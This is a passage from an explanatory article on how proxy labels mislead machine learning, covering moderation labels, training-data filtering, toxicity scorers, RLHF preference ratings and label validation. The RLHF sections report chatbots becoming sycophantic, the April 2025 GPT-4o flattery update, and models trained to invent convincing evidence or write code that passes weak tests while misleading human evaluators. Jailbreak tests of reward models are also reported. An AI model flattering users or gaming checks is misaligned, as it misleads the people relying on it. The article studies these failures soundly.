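| Forum comments | negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |

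In the *descriptive* condition, workers answered yes or no for each feature without knowing about the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of the three. In the *normative* condition, other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, giving 40,000 judgements per condition for each rule.

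For all four rules, the descriptive answers produced more violations on average, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 percent of the individual meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. The difference was often greater for items that people disagreed about. Among meals where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels went against the majority, it was significant for 63 percent.

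Some of this could be arithmetic. If each of three questions has a 10 percent chance of getting a mistaken yes, and the mistakes are independent, 27 percent of acceptable items will appear to break the rule. But workers in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often, so arithmetic can't explain all of it.

Missing context might also have caused the difference. Workers could interpret "a lot of bare skin" differently for a beach than for an office. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which workers still answered only the factual questions but knew the purpose, such as judging whether clothes were suitable for an office or school. The labels still differed significantly from the normative ones. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4 to 10 percent.

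Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a wrongful finding costs *w* and a missed violation costs *m*. Someone who wants to keep the expected cost low should find a violation only if its probability is above

w / (w + m)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as missing one, the threshold is 67 percent. A worker who is 60 percent sure that a dog is large would then tick "large" but wouldn't ban it from the building. The experiment didn't measure how bad workers considered each error, so this explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested.

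The researchers next trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's judgments of whether the rules were violated. For all four rules, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted more false violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it does from adding 20 to 40 percent random label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

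For comments, replacing a small language model with a larger one improved accuracy by 2.1 percent when both were trained on descriptive labels. Training the small model on normative labels instead improved accuracy by 5.5 percent. The difference between these improvements wasn't statistically significant, but the result suggests that a developer should review the questions it asks labellers before paying for a larger model.

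The effect on ordinary moderation may be smaller than these results imply. The gap for comments was among the smallest, and the researchers chose items that arguably contained at least one forbidden feature. Most online comments are easier to judge, though the disputed ones are those that lead to appeals.

A forum that wants software to enforce its rules as people would should train it on normative labels. Those labels don't measure harm either, because the people who assign them give a comment's author the benefit of the doubt, and a missed violation may hurt the person the comment insults. A model trained on descriptive labels is harsher than human judges, but this experiment can't show which model would better protect the people under attack.

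### Removing text before training

Developers also use these stand-ins to choose training data for language models. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of web pages that Google researchers used to train the language model T5. Its creators removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where dropping a harmless phrase does little damage.

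In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the C4 web corpus with and without its word-list filter, which reduced it from 395 million to 365 million pages. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic and found that only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

They then used software to estimate the dialect of each page.

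| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

The dialect software was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some web pages, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22 and 36 percent respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were thus the kind the filter was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

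The word list explains only part of the imbalance. Only 0.07 percent of the pages in the finished corpus were in African American English. The 42 percent removal rate implies a share of about 0.11 percent before the word list was applied, so most of the shortage must come from the web pages available or from the earlier filters. Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained without such text will work less well for the people who write it.

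This sort of loss is hard to find by labeling sentences. The taxonomy of representational harms by Corvi and colleagues includes erasure, which leaves no sentence for an annotator to rate.

Some developers, including Google and DeepMind, have filtered training text with Perspective instead of a word list. Perspective can consider the whole sentence, but Hartmann and colleagues describe a further problem when researchers also use it to evaluate the resulting model. Suppose that, in every 1,000 answers, a model gives 50 with friendly swearing and 50 that politely demean a group, and that the scorer flags only the swearing. Filtering the training data with the same scorer may reduce the swearing to 5 answers while the demeaning ones stay at 50. The measured toxicity rate then drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, with no reduction in harm.

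### The case for using stand-ins

Developers still have reason to score toxicity automatically, because they need to test many versions of a model on large numbers of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts, a common test, has about 100,000 half-finished sentences for a model to complete. If three people each spent ten seconds on every completion, scoring one version of the model would take them about 830 hours in total. Perspective takes about a tenth of a second per completion, so it could score the same set in under three hours, and it has always been free.

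Knowing that a model rarely produces blatant abuse is also useful. Lee and Lee write in *Towards Safe and Ethical AI* that OpenAI reported toxic completions from GPT-4 on this test only 0.73 percent of the time. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective did better than academic hate-speech models on realistic data, although its results were poor in absolute terms. Imperfect measures may be the only ones developers have.

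Researchers can use several measures together, which makes a fault in any one of them less likely to go unnoticed. *BOLD Dataset and Metrics for Measuring Biases in Open Ended Language Generation* combined sentiment, regard, toxicity and other scores over 23,679 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, and checked the scores against the judgements of crowd workers. Those judgements are still observer labels, so the check can't reveal a harm that the crowd workers would also miss.

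Such checks can show large errors. Lee and Lee describe one for Llama Guard, a Meta model that graded chatbot answers in an early safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Human annotators reviewed 660 answers that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe and agreed with 358 of those labels (54 percent). They also reviewed 660 answers it had labeled safe and agreed with 572 (87 percent).

The missed cases, 13 percent of the answers labeled "safe", can matter more than the false alarms because most answers get that label. If these error rates applied to all of a chatbot's answers and Llama Guard flagged 10 percent of them, the true unsafe rate would be 0.10 × 54 + 0.90 × 13, or about 17 percent. If a new version of the chatbot halved the flagged share to 5 percent, the true rate would fall only to about 15 percent. The reviewed answers may not have been typical, so the real figures could be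 quite different, but a developer can do the same calculation with a random sample of its own.

Automatic scores for the same text can also change. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without telling its users. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future tools have fixed, public versions. They have also published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can study Perspective after it closes.

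### Measuring the effect on people

Chien and Danks propose that developers work with psychologists and members of the communities that might be harmed to decide which effects matter, and then measure them with established questionnaires for stress, social anxiety or feelings of inadequacy. A developer might find, for example, that a chatbot's answers about great footballers leave girls less confident in their own ability, even though each answer is polite and informative.

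Chien and Danks propose this approach but don't report results from using it, and they describe several obstacles. Users may tire of answering questions after every conversation, and those who keep answering may differ from those who stop. The questionnaires measure a state such as low self-esteem, which has many causes. To attribute that state to a chatbot, researchers would need to compare similar people who had and hadn't used it, which can take many people, as the earlier example of job applications shows. Even this comparison would miss harm to people who never use the chatbot but live among those who do.

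People from an affected group can identify harms more directly by rating the text, but they won't always agree, as the study of reclaimed slurs showed. Hartmann and colleagues recommend defining toxicity together with affected communities and publishing the disagreements instead of averaging them. They acknowledge that a tool which considers who is speaking and who is the target must collect more personal data, often about people whom a leak could seriously hurt.

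Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that developers' reporting on bias was sparse and had declined over time, while outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly. The review covered 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 183 later evaluations, most of them by outsiders. Outsiders can test what a model writes, but usually only the developer knows where the training data came from and who labelled it. The review was limited to properties of the models themselves. Reuel and colleagues point out that connecting a biased output to discrimination in society requires studying how people use the model and what happens to them afterwards.

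## Preference ratings used to train chatbots

Asking people which of a chatbot's answers they prefer is a quicker way to judge the chatbot than studying its effects on them. Developers also use these choices to train chatbots.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to comment on her plan for a café and gets two answers. One praises the plan, and the other points out that the budget leaves out rent. A rater, who may be a paid worker, the person who asked the question or another language model, picks one. The question, both answers and the choice form one row of a *preference dataset*. The choice is the label, used as a stand-in for whether an answer is true and good for the user, but it records only which answer the rater picked.

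### From choices to a trained chatbot

Developers use the choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a number called its reward. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends on their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chance that a rater chooses A is 50 percent if the rewards are equal and 73 percent if A's reward is one point higher. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters chose A, for example, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(60/40), about 0.41.

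Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that earn high rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people, or from a model that predicts their choices, this is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

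Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result, in which the new chance of giving answer y is proportional to

(original chance of y) × e^(β·r(y))

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. With a lead of 0.41, it will give A 60 percent of the time if β is 1, 88 percent if β is 5 and 98 percent if β is 10. A modest majority among raters can therefore become an answer that almost every user receives.

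### Raters with different needs

If 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, the two groups may have different needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

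An invented example shows the arithmetic. The numbers are the value of each answer to each type of user.

| | Share of users | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income users | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lower-income users | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. But B is far more useful on average, because it serves the majority almost as well as A does, while A is useless to the other 40 percent.

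Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. This score reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they gain from it.

A better fitting method can't solve this problem in general, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information. Suppose instead that A is worth 1 to the majority and 0.9 to the minority, while B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority. A again wins 60 percent of the comparisons, but its average value is now 0.96 and B's is 0.4. The comparison data would be identical in both cases, even though the best answer would be different.

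Ranking by average value can favour a small group with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be quite dangerous. The voting rule gives the same ranking as average value when the hidden differences between raters affect all answers in the same way, as ordinary random variation might. The two rankings differ in cases like the Pell Grant, where one answer matters a great deal to a few people.

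Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In some of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in others they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both receives no information about which criterion the raters used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the consequences with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

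| Comparisons used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. Cautious scoring judges an answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other gets a low score. The method doesn't need a record of which question the raters answered. But a wide range shows only that raters' standards conflict, and developers still have to decide which standard should take priority.

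### Flattery in the ratings

Sometimes the raters themselves lack the relevant facts. If an answer says that cafés in the area usually pay £2,000 a month in rent, a rater may have no way to check the figure, but she can still tell whether the answer is confident and encouraging. Asking more raters won't help if none of them can check it, just as adding annotators doesn't help when they all see a comment without its thread.

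Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether ratings reward *sycophancy*, in which a chatbot seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF for 23 features, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

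They next wrote questions around 266 common misconceptions and scored the answers with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. A convincing answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a plain correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had chosen each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

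Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly available reward models. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The responses that agreed got a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training a chatbot to increase its reward can therefore make it more sycophantic on some questions even if it becomes more honest on others.

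Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded both the user's claim and the response to it. They examined HH-RLHF, user votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset from five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference, in points |
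|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. The difference was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims on moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

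These results are evidence against the simple explanation that raters just like to see users flattered. The difference between the datasets suggests that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask and how. A language model did the grading, and although it matched the human majority on 92 percent of test items, it may miss some of the same things people do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train chatbots on the three datasets, so they couldn't measure how much a small preference grows during training.

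Users can also approve of responses that are not good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality than other responses. The experiments also linked sycophantic AI to weaker prosocial intentions and more dependence. A developer who trained a chatbot on those quality ratings would reward the responses with the worse effects.

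### Persuasive wrong answers

Ratings might also train a chatbot to argue better for wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and programming problems. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

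| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and made fewer obvious logical errors.

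However, the story results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind those results and found that the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but couldn't check it against the story. The code also cut the chatbot's copies of the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer.

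Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer chatbot that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer chatbot, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference.

They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they don't know whether the new chatbot's remaining errors would be more persuasive. Their results make the original study weak evidence about training with adequate information. But that study is still a good example of missing context, because a model that can't find the right answer can be rewarded for sounding convincing.

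### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem in a public product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

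A thumbs-up is close to a self-report label, because it comes from the person the answer was for. It is good evidence that the user liked the answer when they read it, but not that they will still think the advice was good a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the model's flattery, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

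By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

The company called its explanation an early assessment. Because it had combined several changes, the explanation doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed on its own. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such data can cause problems because a user with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. They predict more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers than when someone else does. The three datasets don't settle whether this prediction is right. The large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it,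 but many raters in Community Alignment also wrote their own prompts.

### Recording who the raters are

Datasets can preserve differences between raters by recording each person's choices separately. PRISM does this for about 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, which has much more data for each rater, with a median of 26 conversations per participant compared with 6 in PRISM. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices between the same answers.

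Community Alignment also deliberately gives raters more varied answers to choose from. If both answers to a question about caring for an elderly parent recommend the same thing, a rater's choice can't show that she would have preferred different advice. Language models tend to produce similar answers by default, so ratings can miss such preferences even when researchers describe the raters carefully.

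*PLURAL* (2026), another multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. A rater's country is also a poor guide to her income or what she wants from an answer. The same rater may also choose differently at different times, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to check datasets for the effects of changes in a rater's state.

### Rewards for individual users

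With enough choices from each person, developers could give each user a separate reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward averages their choices and scores both styles about the same, which suits neither user.

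Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether personal rewards predict people's choices better. Their model adds two parts:

reward for a user = shared reward + that user's personal adjustment

On the Community Alignment dataset, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. The adjustments also showed no reliable benefit on PRISM. For new users with only five recorded choices, adding an adjustment lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points.

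People may still want different answers. In artificial data where users had strongly opposed tastes, a user's own reward predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's reward did. The method can therefore find large differences, but it may miss weaker ones or those that its numerical summaries of the answers don't capture. The researchers tested only two real datasets and one underlying reward model.

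They also found that an earlier method had seemed so accurate because of a coding error. The code stored the preferred answers as ordinary text but the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Fixing the error reduced accuracy from about 98 to 59 percent.

Describing the user to a reward model doesn't necessarily help either. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one meets a particular user's stated needs and the other ignores them. Without information about the user, the best model chose correctly 75.9 percent of the time in its best subject area. Adding the user's past questions made reward models less accurate on average, but converting those questions into a list of likely needs restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original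 level.

Even the 75.9 percent may overstate how well reward models judge personal needs. Human checkers also rated the rejected answers lower for general helpfulness, for example 4.55 out of 5 against 4.95 in the lifestyle questions. A model could therefore get some pairs right just by choosing the answer that is more helpful in general. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so a higher correlation may be hard to reach without asking the user.

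Personal information can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 chatbots a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Information that helps a chatbot meet a user's needs may therefore make it less likely to correct her.

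### Ratings written by models

Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers also use language models as raters. The reward model for Claude 2, for instance, combined human choices about helpfulness with AI choices about harmlessness. A model can apply written criteria to millions of answers, but its choices are still observer labels and depend on the criteria.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and those for supportiveness penalised responses that challenged the user's position.

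For each of 20 such values, the researchers then trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one on instructions that favoured the value and the other on instructions that favoured its opposite.

| Grading instructions | Inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Favoured the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favoured the opposite | 36.9% |

The copy trained to show the value inappropriately agreed more often for all 20 values, and the difference grew during training. The largest difference was 6 points, for supportiveness. However, the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can reward flattery, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

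### Rewards that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can replace approval with a test. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, or use a proof checker to verify a mathematical argument. Shapira and colleagues point out that a correctly specified check does not favour an answer for agreeing with the user.

Passing a check can still be a poor proxy for correctness. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because human evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's code was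 also harder to read, though the ICLR Blogposts analysis suggests that a strict length limit may have encouraged this.

More thorough tests would help. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. But no program can test whether a café's business plan will succeed.

For questions like that, Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the human ratings and subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest change that would stop training from increasing such agreement. They haven't tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Developers would need to know which of the users' beliefs were false and reliably detect when an answer agrees with them, even implicitly.

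## Testing and repairing labels

A developer needs information from outside the dataset to find out whether a label is wrong. The most direct way to get it is to use a *validation sample*, a random subset of cases for which researchers measure what the label is meant to represent, or something closer to it than the label. They then compare this measurement with the label, separately for each group.

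### Checking a random sample

The health service with a town and some villages could send doctors to examine 500 randomly chosen people in each place. If the clinic's records are as faulty as the earlier example assumed, the doctors should find roughly this:

| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, already on record | 90 | 60 |
| People who don't need care | 400 | 400 |
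| Of these, wrongly on record | 20 | 20 |

The clinic therefore records 90 percent of true need in the town and 60 percent in the villages. The village figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the difference is clear. If the doctors examined only 50 villagers, about ten would need care, and the margin of error would grow to 30 points. A validation sample therefore has to be large enough to include enough true cases from the smallest group.

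The sample also has to be random. Doctors who examined only people in the clinic's waiting room would miss the villagers who don't visit. Dell and Rambachan (2026) describe a similar mistake in *The Measurement Revolution*. Researchers studying a rare subject often check a model's labels only on texts that contain certain keywords, although the model may make different errors on the rest. They can still check texts that are likely to be relevant more often, if every text has a known chance of selection above zero and they weight the results accordingly.

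A better measure must also include the information the original label lacked. Dell and Rambachan distinguish between constructs that people can judge from the data alone and those that require outside information. A careful reader can tell whether a post is about inflation, but nobody can determine a household's consumption from a satellite image of its lights at night. Even careful experts may repeat the original annotators' mistake if they reread a comment without its thread.

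Parikh and colleagues tried to find biased outlines in images without using better labels. Their method trains a model on some of the images, applies it to the others and counts the pixels where the model's confident predictions differ from the outline. If most of the differences are in one group and run in one direction, annotators may have drawn that group's outlines too small or too large. This is an easy way to find images worth rechecking, but Parikh and colleagues call the results proxy estimates because the model may be wrong instead of the outline. Their repair gives every image an outline in the style of one group's labels, so someone has to know which group's labels are cleaner. An automatic version chooses the group that the model learns more easily, but that could be because the group's pictures are easier.

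### Comparing a measure with other measures

Two older tests from psychology use measures that researchers may already have. A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. The hospital algorithm's scores had poor convergent validity, since Black patients had more chronic conditions and worse test results than White patients with the same score. A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't mainly track something else. For example, depression and anxiety often occur together, so a depression questionnaire will predict anxiety to some extent. If it predicts anxiety just as well as depression, doctors can't rely on it to choose between treatments.

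Researchers have usually judged discriminant validity by comparing correlations, with no agreed limit on how much is too much. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test with five steps:

1. Choose one or more outcomes that the model may legitimately predict, and one that it must not mainly predict, such as race.
2. Use some held-out data to convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome.
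3. Use other held-out data to measure how far each probability was from what happened to each person.
4. Test whether the errors for the forbidden outcome are reliably larger. If there are several legitimate outcomes, rank all the outcomes from best to worst predicted for each person, and compare the forbidden outcome's average rank with the ranks that random shuffling produces.
5. When testing several models or several forbidden outcomes, use stricter thresholds for significance, so that a model is less likely to pass by luck.

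The test starts by assuming that the model predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as a legitimate one. Passing is therefore evidence that the model doesn't have this fault, but a model may fail simply because there was too little data.

Coston tried the test on a model that used law students' admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three legitimate outcomes for 45.7 percent of students and better than all three for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91 percent. A second model, which Coston trained to hide race, also failed.

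The 91 percent is less striking than it looks, because 93 percent of the students in the data are White. A model with no information about individual students could give each one a 93 percent chance of being White and be nearly right about almost all of them. For first-year grades, the same model could do no better than 50 percent. Converting scores into probabilities doesn't remove this advantage in predicting race.

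A measure that doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups gives better evidence. The first model ranked a White student above a non-White student 89 percent of the time, but ranked a student with high first-year grades above one with low grades only 63 percent of the time. This supports Coston's concern about that model, but the case against the second model is weaker. Training it to hide race reduced the correlation between its predictions and race from 0.39 to 0.10, so its failure may mostly reflect the make-up of the data.

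Coston also tested COMPAS, the commercial crime-risk score, with rearrest within two years as the legitimate outcome. The score failed for age (being under 25) and narrowly failed for race (p = 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025). It is therefore unclear whether COMPAS measures much more than youth, although people under 25 are also a minority in the data, which gives age a similar advantage. Even a clear pass would have shown only that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts age or race. As Coston points out, rearrest could still be a poor measure of crime.

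### When nobody can observe the construct

With several imperfect measures, researchers can sometimes estimate how good each one is without ever observing the construct. Suppose there are three measures of health, and each equals true health plus an error of its own. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be their correlations with true health. If the errors are unrelated to health and to each other, the correlation between the first two measures is *ab*, between the first and third *ac*, and between the second and third *bc*. It follows that

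a² = (ab × ac) / bc

and everything on the right is observable. If the three correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, then a² is 0.64 and *a* is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*.

The formula can mislead because it assumes that the errors are unrelated. Suppose the second and third measures both depend on how often a patient sees a doctor, and this raises the correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.45. The formula now gives about 0.65, 0.73 and 0.61 for the three measures. The first measure is still the best, but it appears worse than the second because the error shared by the second and third measures inflates their estimates.

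This is a serious problem when the measures come from language models. Dell and Rambachan explain that for yes/no labels, three annotators are enough to estimate each one's error rate if they do better than chance and make independent mistakes. But language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. Research that Dell and Rambachan cite found that leading models tend to get the same items wrong, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Agreement between three chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

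In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers vary an assumption they can't check and see whether their conclusion changes. For instance, the clinic's records are consistent with either 13 or 20 percent of villagers needing care, depending on how much need goes unrecorded. Suppose the service will open a second clinic if more than 15 percent of villagers need care. More than 15 percent do if the existing clinic records less than about 78 percent of true need. Dell and Rambachan call such a threshold, where a conclusion fails, the *breakdown value*. Local doctors may be confident that the recording rate is below 78 percent even if they don't know it exactly.

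### Changing the label

The most direct repair is to train on a better label, if one exists. In the hospital experiment, replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Two of that study's researchers later worked with others on a case in which patients supplied the better label themselves.

Radiologists usually grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or other problems outside the knee may make their pain worse, or the grade may miss a source of pain inside the knee.

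The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, using only the X-ray. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other people and compared how much of the racial gap in pain its predictions and the radiologists' grades each accounted for.

| Patients compared | Gap in pain score, in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
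|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | – |
| With the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| With the same prediction from the network | 6.1 | 43% |

Much of the pain that the grades left unexplained therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee. The network also accounted for about twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grades did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

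The network can learn only the part of patients' pain ratings that correlates with something in the image. The design therefore avoids a common objection to self-reports, which is that patients may rate the same pain differently and that stress may add to their pain.

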